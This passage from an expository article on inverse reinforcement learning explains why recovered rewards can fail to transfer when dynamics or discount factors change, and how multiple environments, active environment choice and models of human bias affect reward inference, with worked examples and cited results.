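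For soft-optimal agents, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81 from using the negative reward. With the new dynamics as printed in the paper, the loss is only about 1.1, because the bonus for randomness keeps both agents using both buttons. The lamp is on 66% of the time for the agent with the true reward and 36% of the time for the agent with the negative reward. The 4.81 is correct for slightly different dynamics, in which the lamp never goes off once it is on and the agent chooses only while it is off, so the printed version is probably a misprint. Without the bonus, the averages are 9.5 and 5.0 under both versions.

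Buttons that do very little are nearly as bad as buttons that do nothing. In another of the paper's environments, the lamp comes on with a probability of 75%, except that pressing the first button while it is off can lower that slightly. If the probability drops to 74%, a soft-optimal agent that likes the light presses that button 49.8% of the time, and one that dislikes it 50.2%. An observer who knew the agent's exact policy could tell which agent it was, but one who had only recordings would need about 190,000 presses made while the lamp was off for the more common choice to give the right answer 97.5% of the time.

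*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more generally. It measures how strongly a soft-optimal agent's policy responds to each possible change in its reward. If the policy doesn't respond to a change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. The recovered reward transfers only to environments where the agent's behaviour depends on much the same parts of the reward. The agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its attitude to the light while the buttons are disconnected, but depends only on that attitude after the rewiring.

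### A change of discount factor

The A-B-goal world shows how a recovered reward can fail when only the discount factor changes. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Suppose an observer watches an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and recovers the shaped version of this reward in which B has a potential of 5. The recovered reward gives 4.5 for moving from A to B, −0.5 for each step spent waiting at B, and −4 for reaching the goal.

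Someone now trains an agent on this reward with a discount factor of γ′. At B, going to the goal is worth −4, and staying forever is worth −0.5 ÷ (1 − γ′). When γ′ is 0.9, staying is worth −5, so the agent goes to the goal. When γ′ is below 0.875, staying is worth more than −4 (at 0.8, it is worth −2.5), so the agent moves to B and stays there forever. Under the true reward, the agent would go straight to the goal at any discount factor above zero.

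The shaping adds a reward of 4.5 when the agent reaches B, a penalty of 0.5 for each step it waits there, and a penalty of 5 when it leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalties for waiting forever total 5, the same as the penalty for leaving, so the reward of 1 for the goal makes leaving the better choice. An agent that cares sufficiently less about the future would rather stay at B.

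We can work out the size of the distortion by repeating the earlier sum for potential shaping, but with the old discount factor γ inside the reward and the new one, γ′, outside it:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma'^{\,t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t}\gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

When the two discount factors are equal, the last term vanishes and only the harmless −Φ(s₀) remains. Otherwise, the agent gets an extra (γ − γ′)Φ every time it enters a state. Even a tiny difference between the discount factors can matter, because the potential can be arbitrarily large. A discount factor of 0.89 is enough to keep the agent at B forever if B has a potential above 11, and 0.899 is enough if the potential is above 101. An increase can also do harm, since at 0.91 a potential above 91 makes the agent stay at A forever.

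Some of the rewards that fit still predict correctly after the change. The version that used the states' original values as potentials gives zero reward for advancing and a small negative reward for waiting, so the agent goes to the goal at any discount factor. The version with a potential of 10 at A and 0 at B fails sooner than the others, since it keeps the agent at A once the discount factor falls below about 0.89. All of these rewards fit the old behaviour perfectly, so the fit doesn't show which will fail.

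### A change in the odds

Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and another action earns 1 for certain. The true reward for reaching either X or Y is 0, so the agent always takes the certain 1. Next-state redistribution allows the observer to recover 10 for X and −10 for Y instead, or the reverse, because the average is still 0. These are the average rewards for the uncertain action when the probability of X rises to 60%:

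| Reward for X | Reward for Y | Average at 50–50 | Average at 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 2 |
| −10 | 10 | 0 | −2 |

A planner with the reward in the middle row now gives up a certain reward of 1 for an action that is really worth nothing. If the rewards were 1,000 and −1,000, a rise from 50% to 50.1% would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which the agent's preference is completely reversed. A robot moves on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it steers right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps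 to the left. Under both rewards, steering right earns an average of 1, steering left earns −1, and steering up or down earns 0. On firm ground, where the robot never slips diagonally, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

### When shaping is harmless

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) repeats a common warning that a shaped reward may stop producing optimal behaviour when the dynamics change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Both statements are right, despite the apparent contradiction, because they are about rewards written in different forms.

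The proof is about shaping that depends on the pair of states the agent actually passes through, which cancels along any run, whatever the dynamics. The warning applies when someone has averaged the shaping over the possible next states to get a reward for each state and action:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{old dynamics}}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

The average contains the old transition probabilities, and it keeps them when the reward moves to a new environment.

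The shaped reward with a potential of 5 at B shows the difference. In the original world, each action has only one outcome, so a reward of −4 for reaching the goal from B is the same as a reward of −4 for trying to. Now let the ground at B become slippery, so that an attempt to reach the goal fails 30% of the time and leaves the agent at B. If the reward depends on pairs of states, a failed attempt costs 0.5, like any other step that ends where it began. If it depends on the action, a failed attempt costs 4. With the discount factor still at 0.9, the agent's options at B are worth:

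| Reward | Trying until it reaches the goal | Staying at B forever |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.96 | 0 |
| Shaped, written on pairs of states | −4.04 | −5 |
| Shaped, written on actions | −5.48 | −5 |

The shaped reward, when defined on pairs of states, still favours the goal by 0.96, as the true reward does, but it makes the agent stay at B if it is defined on actions instead.

Many IRL methods return a reward for each state and action. An analyst can't recalculate the average potential of the next state for the new dynamics, because the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the potentials. Defining the reward on pairs of states avoids this problem but allows reward to be redistributed among possible next states, so the recovered reward can still mispredict when the transition probabilities change.

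### The impossibility theorems

Skalse and Abate prove that these failures are possible after any change in the dynamics, however small, and after any change in the discount factor if the agent's actions sometimes affect which state comes next. In both cases, some rewards that produce the same behaviour in the old environment have different optimal policies in the new one. The result for dynamics holds for every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under next-state redistribution of the reward, and the result for discount factors holds for every model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping. Both groups include the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models.

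They also prove stronger versions using their STARC distance, which is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for exact opposites. For any behaviour the observer might see, some pair of rewards both fit it but have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment. At least one of the pair must then be about 0.5 or more away from the true reward.

The examples show why a small change is enough to cause a misprediction. Suppose we add a very large bonus for X and an equally large penalty for Y to any reward that fits, or make the same addition with the signs reversed. Neither addition matters at even odds. At any other odds, the two have opposite effects, and if they are large enough, they outweigh everything else in the reward. A large potential does the same when the discount factor changes.

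Both sets of theorems assume the reward could be any function of the state, the action and the next state. If the observer knows the true reward belongs to a narrower class, there may be fewer rewards to confuse it with, and several of the remedies rely on this.

### How often does it go wrong?

The theorems prove that a badly wrong reward is among those that fit, but not that a method will return it. How often a method returns such a reward depends on how it chooses among the rewards that fit. Suppose A has a potential of zero and the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The agent then still goes straight to the goal if the potential of B is between −8 and 2. A method that picks the potential of B at random between −1 and 1 always returns a reward that transfers. One that picks between −10 and 10 succeeds half the time, and one that picks between −100 and 100 succeeds one time in 20. Predicting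 how well a typical recovered reward will transfer therefore requires knowing what the method's prior or penalty favours. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, and suggest that a method that looks for simple rewards could do better if the true reward is probably simple.

A large STARC distance also doesn't have to mean a large loss, because STARC measures how well two rewards agree about which policies are better, even when those policies earn nearly the same reward. Suppose the lamp's buttons were disconnected, and someone then connects one of them so loosely that pressing it raises the chance of light from 25% to 26%. The true reward and its negative are now at a distance of 1. An optimal agent with the negative reward picks the worst policy available, but that policy earns only 0.09 less true reward than the best one.

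Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for soft-optimal agents, a small enough change in the dynamics can cause only a small loss if the reward depends only on states and actions and its size has a known limit. The limit rules out the enormous bonuses and potentials that the impossibility theorems rely on. But the guarantee is weak in practice. For a world as small as the lamp's, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their bounds guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step only if the transition probabilities change by no more than a few ten-thousandths. The real loss is often much smaller than the bound, as the loosely connected button shows, but an observer who doesn't know the true reward can't check whether it is.

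Zhang and colleagues look at typical environments instead. For rewards that depend only on the state, they give a test of the environment's dynamics. They argue that if the dynamics pass, the recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer to any other dynamics. The test uses the matrix P of probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy. The dynamics pass if P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has the highest rank it can, which is one less than the number of states. They prove that when the transition probabilities are drawn at random, large environments almost always pass.

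The lamp with disconnected buttons passes this test too, even though its true reward depends only on the state and the exact negative of that reward fits just as well. (Zhang and colleagues assume that each state has a single best action, which isn't true of the lamp, but they say this assumption doesn't affect their result.) Randomly drawn dynamics are also a poor model of most real environments, because they almost never include anything the agent can't influence, and real environments contain many such things. A delivery robot can't change the weather, so if rain has no effect on its deliveries, we can't tell from its routes through one city whether it prefers to stay dry. That preference would start to affect its routes if someone moved it to a city with covered streets.

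## What must be observed for a recovered reward to carry over?

To find out whether the delivery robot's reward penalizes getting wet, an observer has to watch it somewhere it can stay dry. Watching an agent in several environments can reveal preferences that had no effect on its behaviour in the first one. An observer who already knows something about the form of the reward can learn it from less observation.

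### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose someone rewires the lamp so that one button leaves it unchanged and the other switches it between on and off. A soft-optimal agent with an entropy weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 for each step with the lamp on. 71% of the time, it presses the button that turns the lamp on or keeps it on. A second agent gets no reward for the light itself, but gets 0.9 for pressing "leave" while the lamp is on or "switch" while it is off. It behaves exactly like the first agent until someone disconnects the buttons. The first agent then presses each button half the time, while the second behaves as before.

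An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can rule out the second explanation. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent differs from the true one by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. If both rewards depend only on the state, the shaping can't depend on the action either, so for any two actions a and b,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,b\big]$$

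In other words, the agent's choice must not affect the average potential of the next state. On the rewired lamp, one button leads to light and the other to darkness, so the two potentials must be equal and only a constant remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials satisfy the equation.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for large environments, adversarial IRL, that can use this restriction. It trains a policy against a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a recorded step came from the expert and not from the policy. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) describes the loop:

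1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each step a reward of log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to step 1.

The discriminator has a special form:

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,s')}{\exp f(s,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

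Here g and h are neural networks. The reward in step 3 is f − log π, so the policy maximises f plus the usual bonus for randomness. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is D = ½, so f equals log π. This f is the trivial reward that only restates the policy, but the method has split it into g, which keeps the reward, and h, which absorbs the shaping. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) notes that when the true reward depends only on the state, g approximates it and h approximates the value function, each up to a constant. On the rewired lamp, g would be 1 higher with the light on than with it off.

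Fu and colleagues report that they could train policies on the recovered rewards even after the dynamics changed significantly, and that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones in these tests.

The guarantee requires the environment's dynamics to be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if every pair of its states is linked.

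A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step fails this condition, because it can only reach black squares from white ones and white squares from black ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observer could add 9 to the reward for every white square and subtract 10 from the reward for every black one. A step on white followed by a step on black adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the robot's behaviour stays the same. If someone later lets the robot stand still, staying on a white square forever earns it an extra 90 under the altered reward, which may be enough to keep it there.

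Decomposability is necessary but not sufficient. When the lamp's buttons do nothing, it can still be on or off at the next step, so its two states are linked. Yet the true reward and its negative both depend only on the state and fit the observed behavior equally well. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues didn't state precisely what the agent's choice of actions has to achieve, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. Their own version also requires that, in environments with chance, the agent has as many actions with independent effects in each state as there are possible next states. Two buttons with the same effect count as one, so the disconnected lamp fails this requirement.

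*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces decomposability with the P − I rank test, which the disconnected lamp also passes. Zhang and colleagues blame many of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning's failures on the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it. They got significantly better transfer by using proximal policy optimisation to recover the reward and soft actor-critic to train on it in the new environment.

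An observer can partly check whether the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if one set of state values explains the agent's preferences between actions in every state. If the agent at the rewired lamp chose light 71% of the time when the lamp was on but 60% of the time when it was off, no state-only reward would fit. But the agent that merely likes pressing buttons passes this check, so the observer would wrongly conclude that it likes the light.

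### Watching in more than one environment

Observing the agent in a second environment can replace the assumption about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) covers the case where an experimenter can choose any dynamics and then watch an optimal agent whose reward depends on the state. Amin and Singh treat rewards as the same if they differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor.

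The experimenter starts by pairing off the states and letting the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. One environment can contain all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at a 30% chance of the best state, the reward for that state is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

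The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 are enough. Amin and Singh recognise that no real experimenter has this much control. Like Ng and Russell's test, their method can't rule out a reward of zero.

Soft-optimal agents reveal more about their rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing such an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or sometimes under two discount factors in the same environment, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. At the rewired lamp, an agent with a discount factor of zero that likes the light presses each button half the time, because a press affects only future rewards, which the agent ignores. One that likes certain presses still chooses them 71% of the time. The two agents behaved identically at a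 discount factor of 0.9, so the second observation distinguishes them.

The general argument uses the earlier formula for all rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent. If the same reward produced policy π₀ under dynamics P₀ and policy π₁ under dynamics P₁, both versions of the formula must give the same answer for every state and action:

$$\alpha\log\pi_0(a \mid s) + V_0(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[V_0(s')\big] = \alpha\log\pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[V_1(s')\big]$$

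The observer knows the policies but not the values V₀ and V₁. A robot with four moves in each of 100 squares gives 400 equations in these 200 unknown values. Adding the same constant to all 200 values leaves the equations true, so at best they determine the values up to that constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run:

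$$\mathrm{rank}\,\big[\,E - \gamma P_0,\;\; E - \gamma P_1\,\big] = 2|S| - 1$$

The matrix has a row for each state and action and two columns for each state. E copies each state's value to all the actions available there, P₀ and P₁ hold the transition probabilities, and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent columns, so the condition allows exactly one free constant. The condition is both necessary and sufficient.

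Rolland and colleagues found that this condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments they tried, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a ten-by-ten grid where random moves replaced the agent's own 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. When only the discount factor differs, the condition is the same as the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single agent. A second discount factor is therefore informative in exactly the environments where knowing that the reward is state-only would have been enough.

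These results assume that the reward is the same in both observations, which is doubtful if the observations are of two different people. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent while its environment changes, as economic conditions often do. The agent then has to adapt fully to each change, or the observer will mistake old habits for preferences.

A deadline can also provide the missing information, because the agent's behaviour changes as time runs out. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this change identifies a reward that stays the same over time, if the observer knows what the final state is worth. In the three-square corridor, observing a soft-optimal robot that starts on the left and has three moves is enough to determine its whole reward up to a constant. Two moves are not enough, because the robot never chooses an action in the right-hand square.

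### What no number of environments reveals

Some preferences remain hidden no matter how many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot identify the reward from any number of agents if the state includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, such as the weather or stock-market fluctuations. The observer can add any reward for sunshine without changing the agent's behaviour, even if some of the environments are sunnier than others.

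A recovered reward that is partly wrong can often still transfer to a new environment. It will transfer if watching the agent there would add no information about the reward, and Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for checking this. In one test, they used a grid of 100 squares with wind from four directions, which made 400 states. The wind pushed the agent, but the agent couldn't affect the wind. After they observed four agents, each in a different mix of winds, observing more agents added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong in places, but it produced the optimal policy under a new mix of winds.

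They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so the first rank condition required a rank of 799, and two environments gave a rank of only 552. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's investment in a third environment where the productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large.

If the observer knows that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, capital and investment, they can determine the weights exactly from the same two environments. Additional environments alone would not have been enough. But assuming these features would have misled the observer if the firm had cared about something else.

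### Two environments can be too alike

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly. If the observer has only recordings of behavior, even a pair of environments that satisfies the condition can be nearly useless, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with the lamp. In the first environment the buttons are disconnected, and in the second a button has a slight effect while the lamp is off. The pair satisfies the condition however small that effect is. But if the effect is tiny, the negative of the true reward fits both agents' behavior almost perfectly and fails badly in the third environment, where the buttons work.

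In each environment, the changes to the reward that shaping allows form a flat surface through the origin. The changes that go undetected in both environments lie where the two surfaces meet. The rank condition requires the surfaces to meet only along the line of constant rewards, but if they meet at a very narrow angle, a change can be close to both surfaces and still far from that line.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constants, so the second one, θ₂, is what matters. Suppose that each observed agent is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, the loss from using that reward is at most

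$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constants η and σ depend on the entropy bonus, the size of the rewards and the environments.

In the lamp example, θ₂ is about 0.37 degrees if the button lowers the chance of light from 75% to 74%, and about 36 degrees if it lowers the chance to zero. With the other constants held fixed, the same small error in fitting the demonstrations could lead to a loss of reward about 9,000 times as large in the first case as in the second.

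The guarantee is far too cautious to use. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the paper's formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁵ even for a world as small as the lamp's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say they describe the worst case. The bound also gets worse as agents become less random, which fits the earlier finding that noisy agents reveal more.

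In their experiment, however, the angle was a good guide. They recovered rewards on a windy grid from two agents, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per agent. The probability that the wind pushed an agent one square further ranged from 1% to 100%. They then tested the rewards in a south wind, and on a grid without wind where the effects of the actions were swapped. A stronger wind made the two training environments differ more, which widened the angle. The recovered rewards were then closer to the true one and transferred better.

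### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, an observer should collect them where they will be most informative. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like square y, which it sometimes passes on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it must like y too, and the distances put bounds on how much it likes y.

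Amin and Singh's algorithm keeps track of all the rewards that fit the behavior observed so far, and picks the maze that is sure to rule out the most. They tested it on ten-by-ten mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was wrong by more than 5 in at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm, the largest error was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The algorithm had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

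*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. Villin and colleagues report that this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but that it has no theoretical guarantee.

Villin and colleagues provide a guarantee for an observer who has a fixed list of environments and can ask a soft-optimal expert for demonstrations in any of them. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how informative a demonstration in each environment would be by how sensitive the expert's policy is to the weights. Their method first cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what earlier demonstrations have revealed. That environment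 is also where the current estimate could cause the largest loss, because the loss in an environment depends on how much the observer still has to learn from it.

After n rounds, the largest loss in any environment on the list falls roughly as 1/n. The rate doesn't depend on the length of the list, although a longer list can require a longer first phase. For an environment that isn't on the list, the loss has a second term that more demonstrations don't reduce. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in that environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the listed ones.

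In their main experiment, each environment had 20 states and five actions. Every method got 100 demonstrations, and the methods that could choose had ten environments to choose from. Villin and colleagues then measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments. In one version the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were near-duplicates and others were unusual. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100:

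| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One imitation policy trained to withstand changes in dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
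| Adversarial imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In both versions, IRL in a single environment did worse than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert, even though transfer is supposed to be the advantage of recovering a reward. Cloning no longer did better once the observer had seen several environments. Having more than one environment mattered much more than choosing them carefully, except when they varied unevenly.

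The largest savings came in a second experiment with 100 random mazes, where active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that no square it can reach is better than another. In both experiments, skipping the first phase worked at least as well as including it, even though the guarantee requires that phase. The experiments used small simulated environments and experts that followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, so the savings with human demonstrators could differ.

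### Recovering the reward with the new environment in view

Even if the observer has decided which reward to look for, limited data will leave errors in the estimate. The usual approach is to recover the reward first and then plan with it in the new environment, treating it as correct. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) call this modular estimation and compare it with a coupled method that does both steps at once.

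An estimate from limited data doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation for the old environment exactly. In the modular approach, whatever error remains goes straight into the reward, and the planner treats it as a preference. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. Its equation for the new environment then effectively contains a correction:

$$\tilde b_2 = b_2 + (I - \Pi)(I - \gamma_1 P_1)^{-1}\, b_1$$

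Here b₁ and b₂ are the amounts by which the estimates fail to satisfy the equations for the old and new environments. P₁ holds the old transition probabilities when the agent always takes the anchor action, whose reward the analyst assumes is known. The matrix (I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹ converts b₁ into an error in the estimated values, and I − Π subtracts the value of the anchor action to give the resulting error in the reward. Adding this term cancels the direct effect of b₁ on the new environment, but errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

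Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The anchor action was giving no treatment. They changed how patients respond in the new environment, and used 2,500 recorded episodes of expert treatment from the old environment and 25,000 episodes from the new one, where the treatments didn't have to be good. They also tried a variant that starts from the modular answer and learns a correction to it. The first two columns give mean squared errors:

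| Method | Error in the reward | Error in the values of states | Loss from the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 5.63 | 83.4 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 4.76 | 6.7 | 0.168 |
| Coupled, starting from the modular answer | 18.62 | 6.4 | 0.168 |

The coupled methods were much better at predicting how well a patient would do, but their treatment decisions were less than 2% better. The variant that starts from the modular answer recovered by far the worst reward, yet its policy was as good as any. An analyst could therefore use either coupled method to get a treatment policy, but this variant would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know what the experts valued. None of the methods can correct a wrong assumption about the anchor action.

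### Predictions that are safe without the true reward

An analyst may need only one particular prediction, and every reward that fits the observed behavior may lead to the same one. Economists call predictions about a changed world counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) cites several papers on when data can determine counterfactuals in models of repeated choice, including Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021).

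The results on shaping cover the simplest case, in which someone adds a known amount to the reward for certain actions, as a subsidy might, and leaves the dynamics and the discount factor unchanged. Any two rewards that fitted the earlier behaviour differ only by shaping. Adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they predict the same new behaviour.

The agent that advances 80% of the time at both A and B illustrates this. Of the two rewards worked out for it earlier, the first sets V to zero and gives −0.22 for reaching the goal, while the second assumes that staying is worth 0 and gives 15.87. These are the predicted chances that the agent advances from B after various changes:

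| Change | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| An extra 1 for each step spent waiting at B | 48% | 48% |
| Half the reward for reaching the goal | 80% | 57% |
| Half of all attempts to reach the goal fail | 80% | 94% |

The analyst can trust the prediction for the extra 1 without knowing which reward is right. Predicting the effect of halving the reward for the goal requires knowing the original reward, because that sets the size of the cut, and the behaviour doesn't determine it. Changing the dynamics also makes the predictions from different rewards differ, as in the earlier examples.

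Cutting the Danish tax on new cars by a fixed number of kroner could be a safe change of this kind, but only if the economist knows how much a krone is worth to car owners relative to the other things they care about, and the cut does not change the dynamics. But the cut would probably also lower the prices of second-hand cars. If owners expect that to affect the later value of their cars, the forecast again depends on which reward the economist chose.

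## What if the agent is not rational in the way the method assumes?

In the examples so far, the observed agent chose its actions exactly as the observer's behavioural model assumed. People don't fit any of the standard models that well. They procrastinate, misjudge the odds and overlook things, in patterns that random noise doesn't capture. If the observer's model doesn't allow for such a mistake, the observer has to explain it as something the person wanted.

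### Lunch at the wrong place

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study people who discount the future *hyperbolically*, meaning that they divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. Unlike with an ordinary discount factor, waiting can then change which of two future rewards looks better, because a reward's value rises sharply when it gets close. For example, the same person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the 30th day comes.

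In their main example, Alice is choosing between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop with two branches. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her, a doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1 with delays in minutes. When she sets out, the café is seven minutes away and the nearer branch is four, so the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the doughnut 6/5 = 1.2, and she heads for the café. Her route takes her past the other branch. When she is one minute from its door and three minutes from the café, the doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so she has a doughnut.

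A person with an ordinary discount factor would not make this trip. They would go to the nearer branch if they preferred the doughnut, or walk on if they preferred the café. A Boltzmann-rational model therefore has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake. If Alice makes the same trip every day, and an observer knows that the café is worth 10 to her and assumes β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the observer will estimate that a doughnut is worth about 11.4. A robot that used this estimate to choose her lunch would bring doughnuts.

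Evans and colleagues extend Bayesian IRL to infer a person's preferences together with their beliefs, their impatience, their noise level and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Beth, unlike Alice, foresees hers, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second branch. An ordinary method might infer that she likes walking. Given three trips, two ending in a doughnut and one at the café, Evans and colleagues find a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. But 59% is only a little better than even, and it rises when the analyst's prior makes noise less likely, so the conclusion that the person gave in to temptation depends partly on the prior.

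### Things the agent did not know

Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading to a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. The same walk would then suggest that she likes noodles.

False beliefs about oneself cause the same problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student knew how long it would take has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Assuming the wrong bias also leads to a wrong conclusion. An observer who attributes the late nights to hyperbolic discounting would infer that the student enjoys them, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

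An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. The shopper saw only one packet and would have bought it whatever their preferences, so the purchase contains no information about what they like. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

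Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids with patches of lava. They gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes, and measured the reward that the robot lost by assuming its own list was the person's. The average loss was about zero when the lists partly overlapped and both included the best route. It was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's routes plus a better one. When the robot's list contained a better route but left out some of the person's, the average loss was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. In the bad cases, the person had picked the better of two bad routes. The worse one wasn't on the robot's list, so the person seemed to have chosen the worst route available, and the robot inferred that they preferred long routes through lava.

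Typical errors were much milder, with a median loss of zero in every group. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out on average if the person would pick the same route from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list. That would help in the lava case, but not in the peanut case, where the robot had already assumed too many options.

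### How much error is harmless?

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model still let an observer recover an adequate reward, by two standards. The stricter one requires the recovered reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, and the looser one only requires it to make the same actions optimal.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that keep the ranking right | Errors that keep the best actions right |
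|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any, if the agent takes its best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Soft optimality | A wrong entropy weight α | No simple description |

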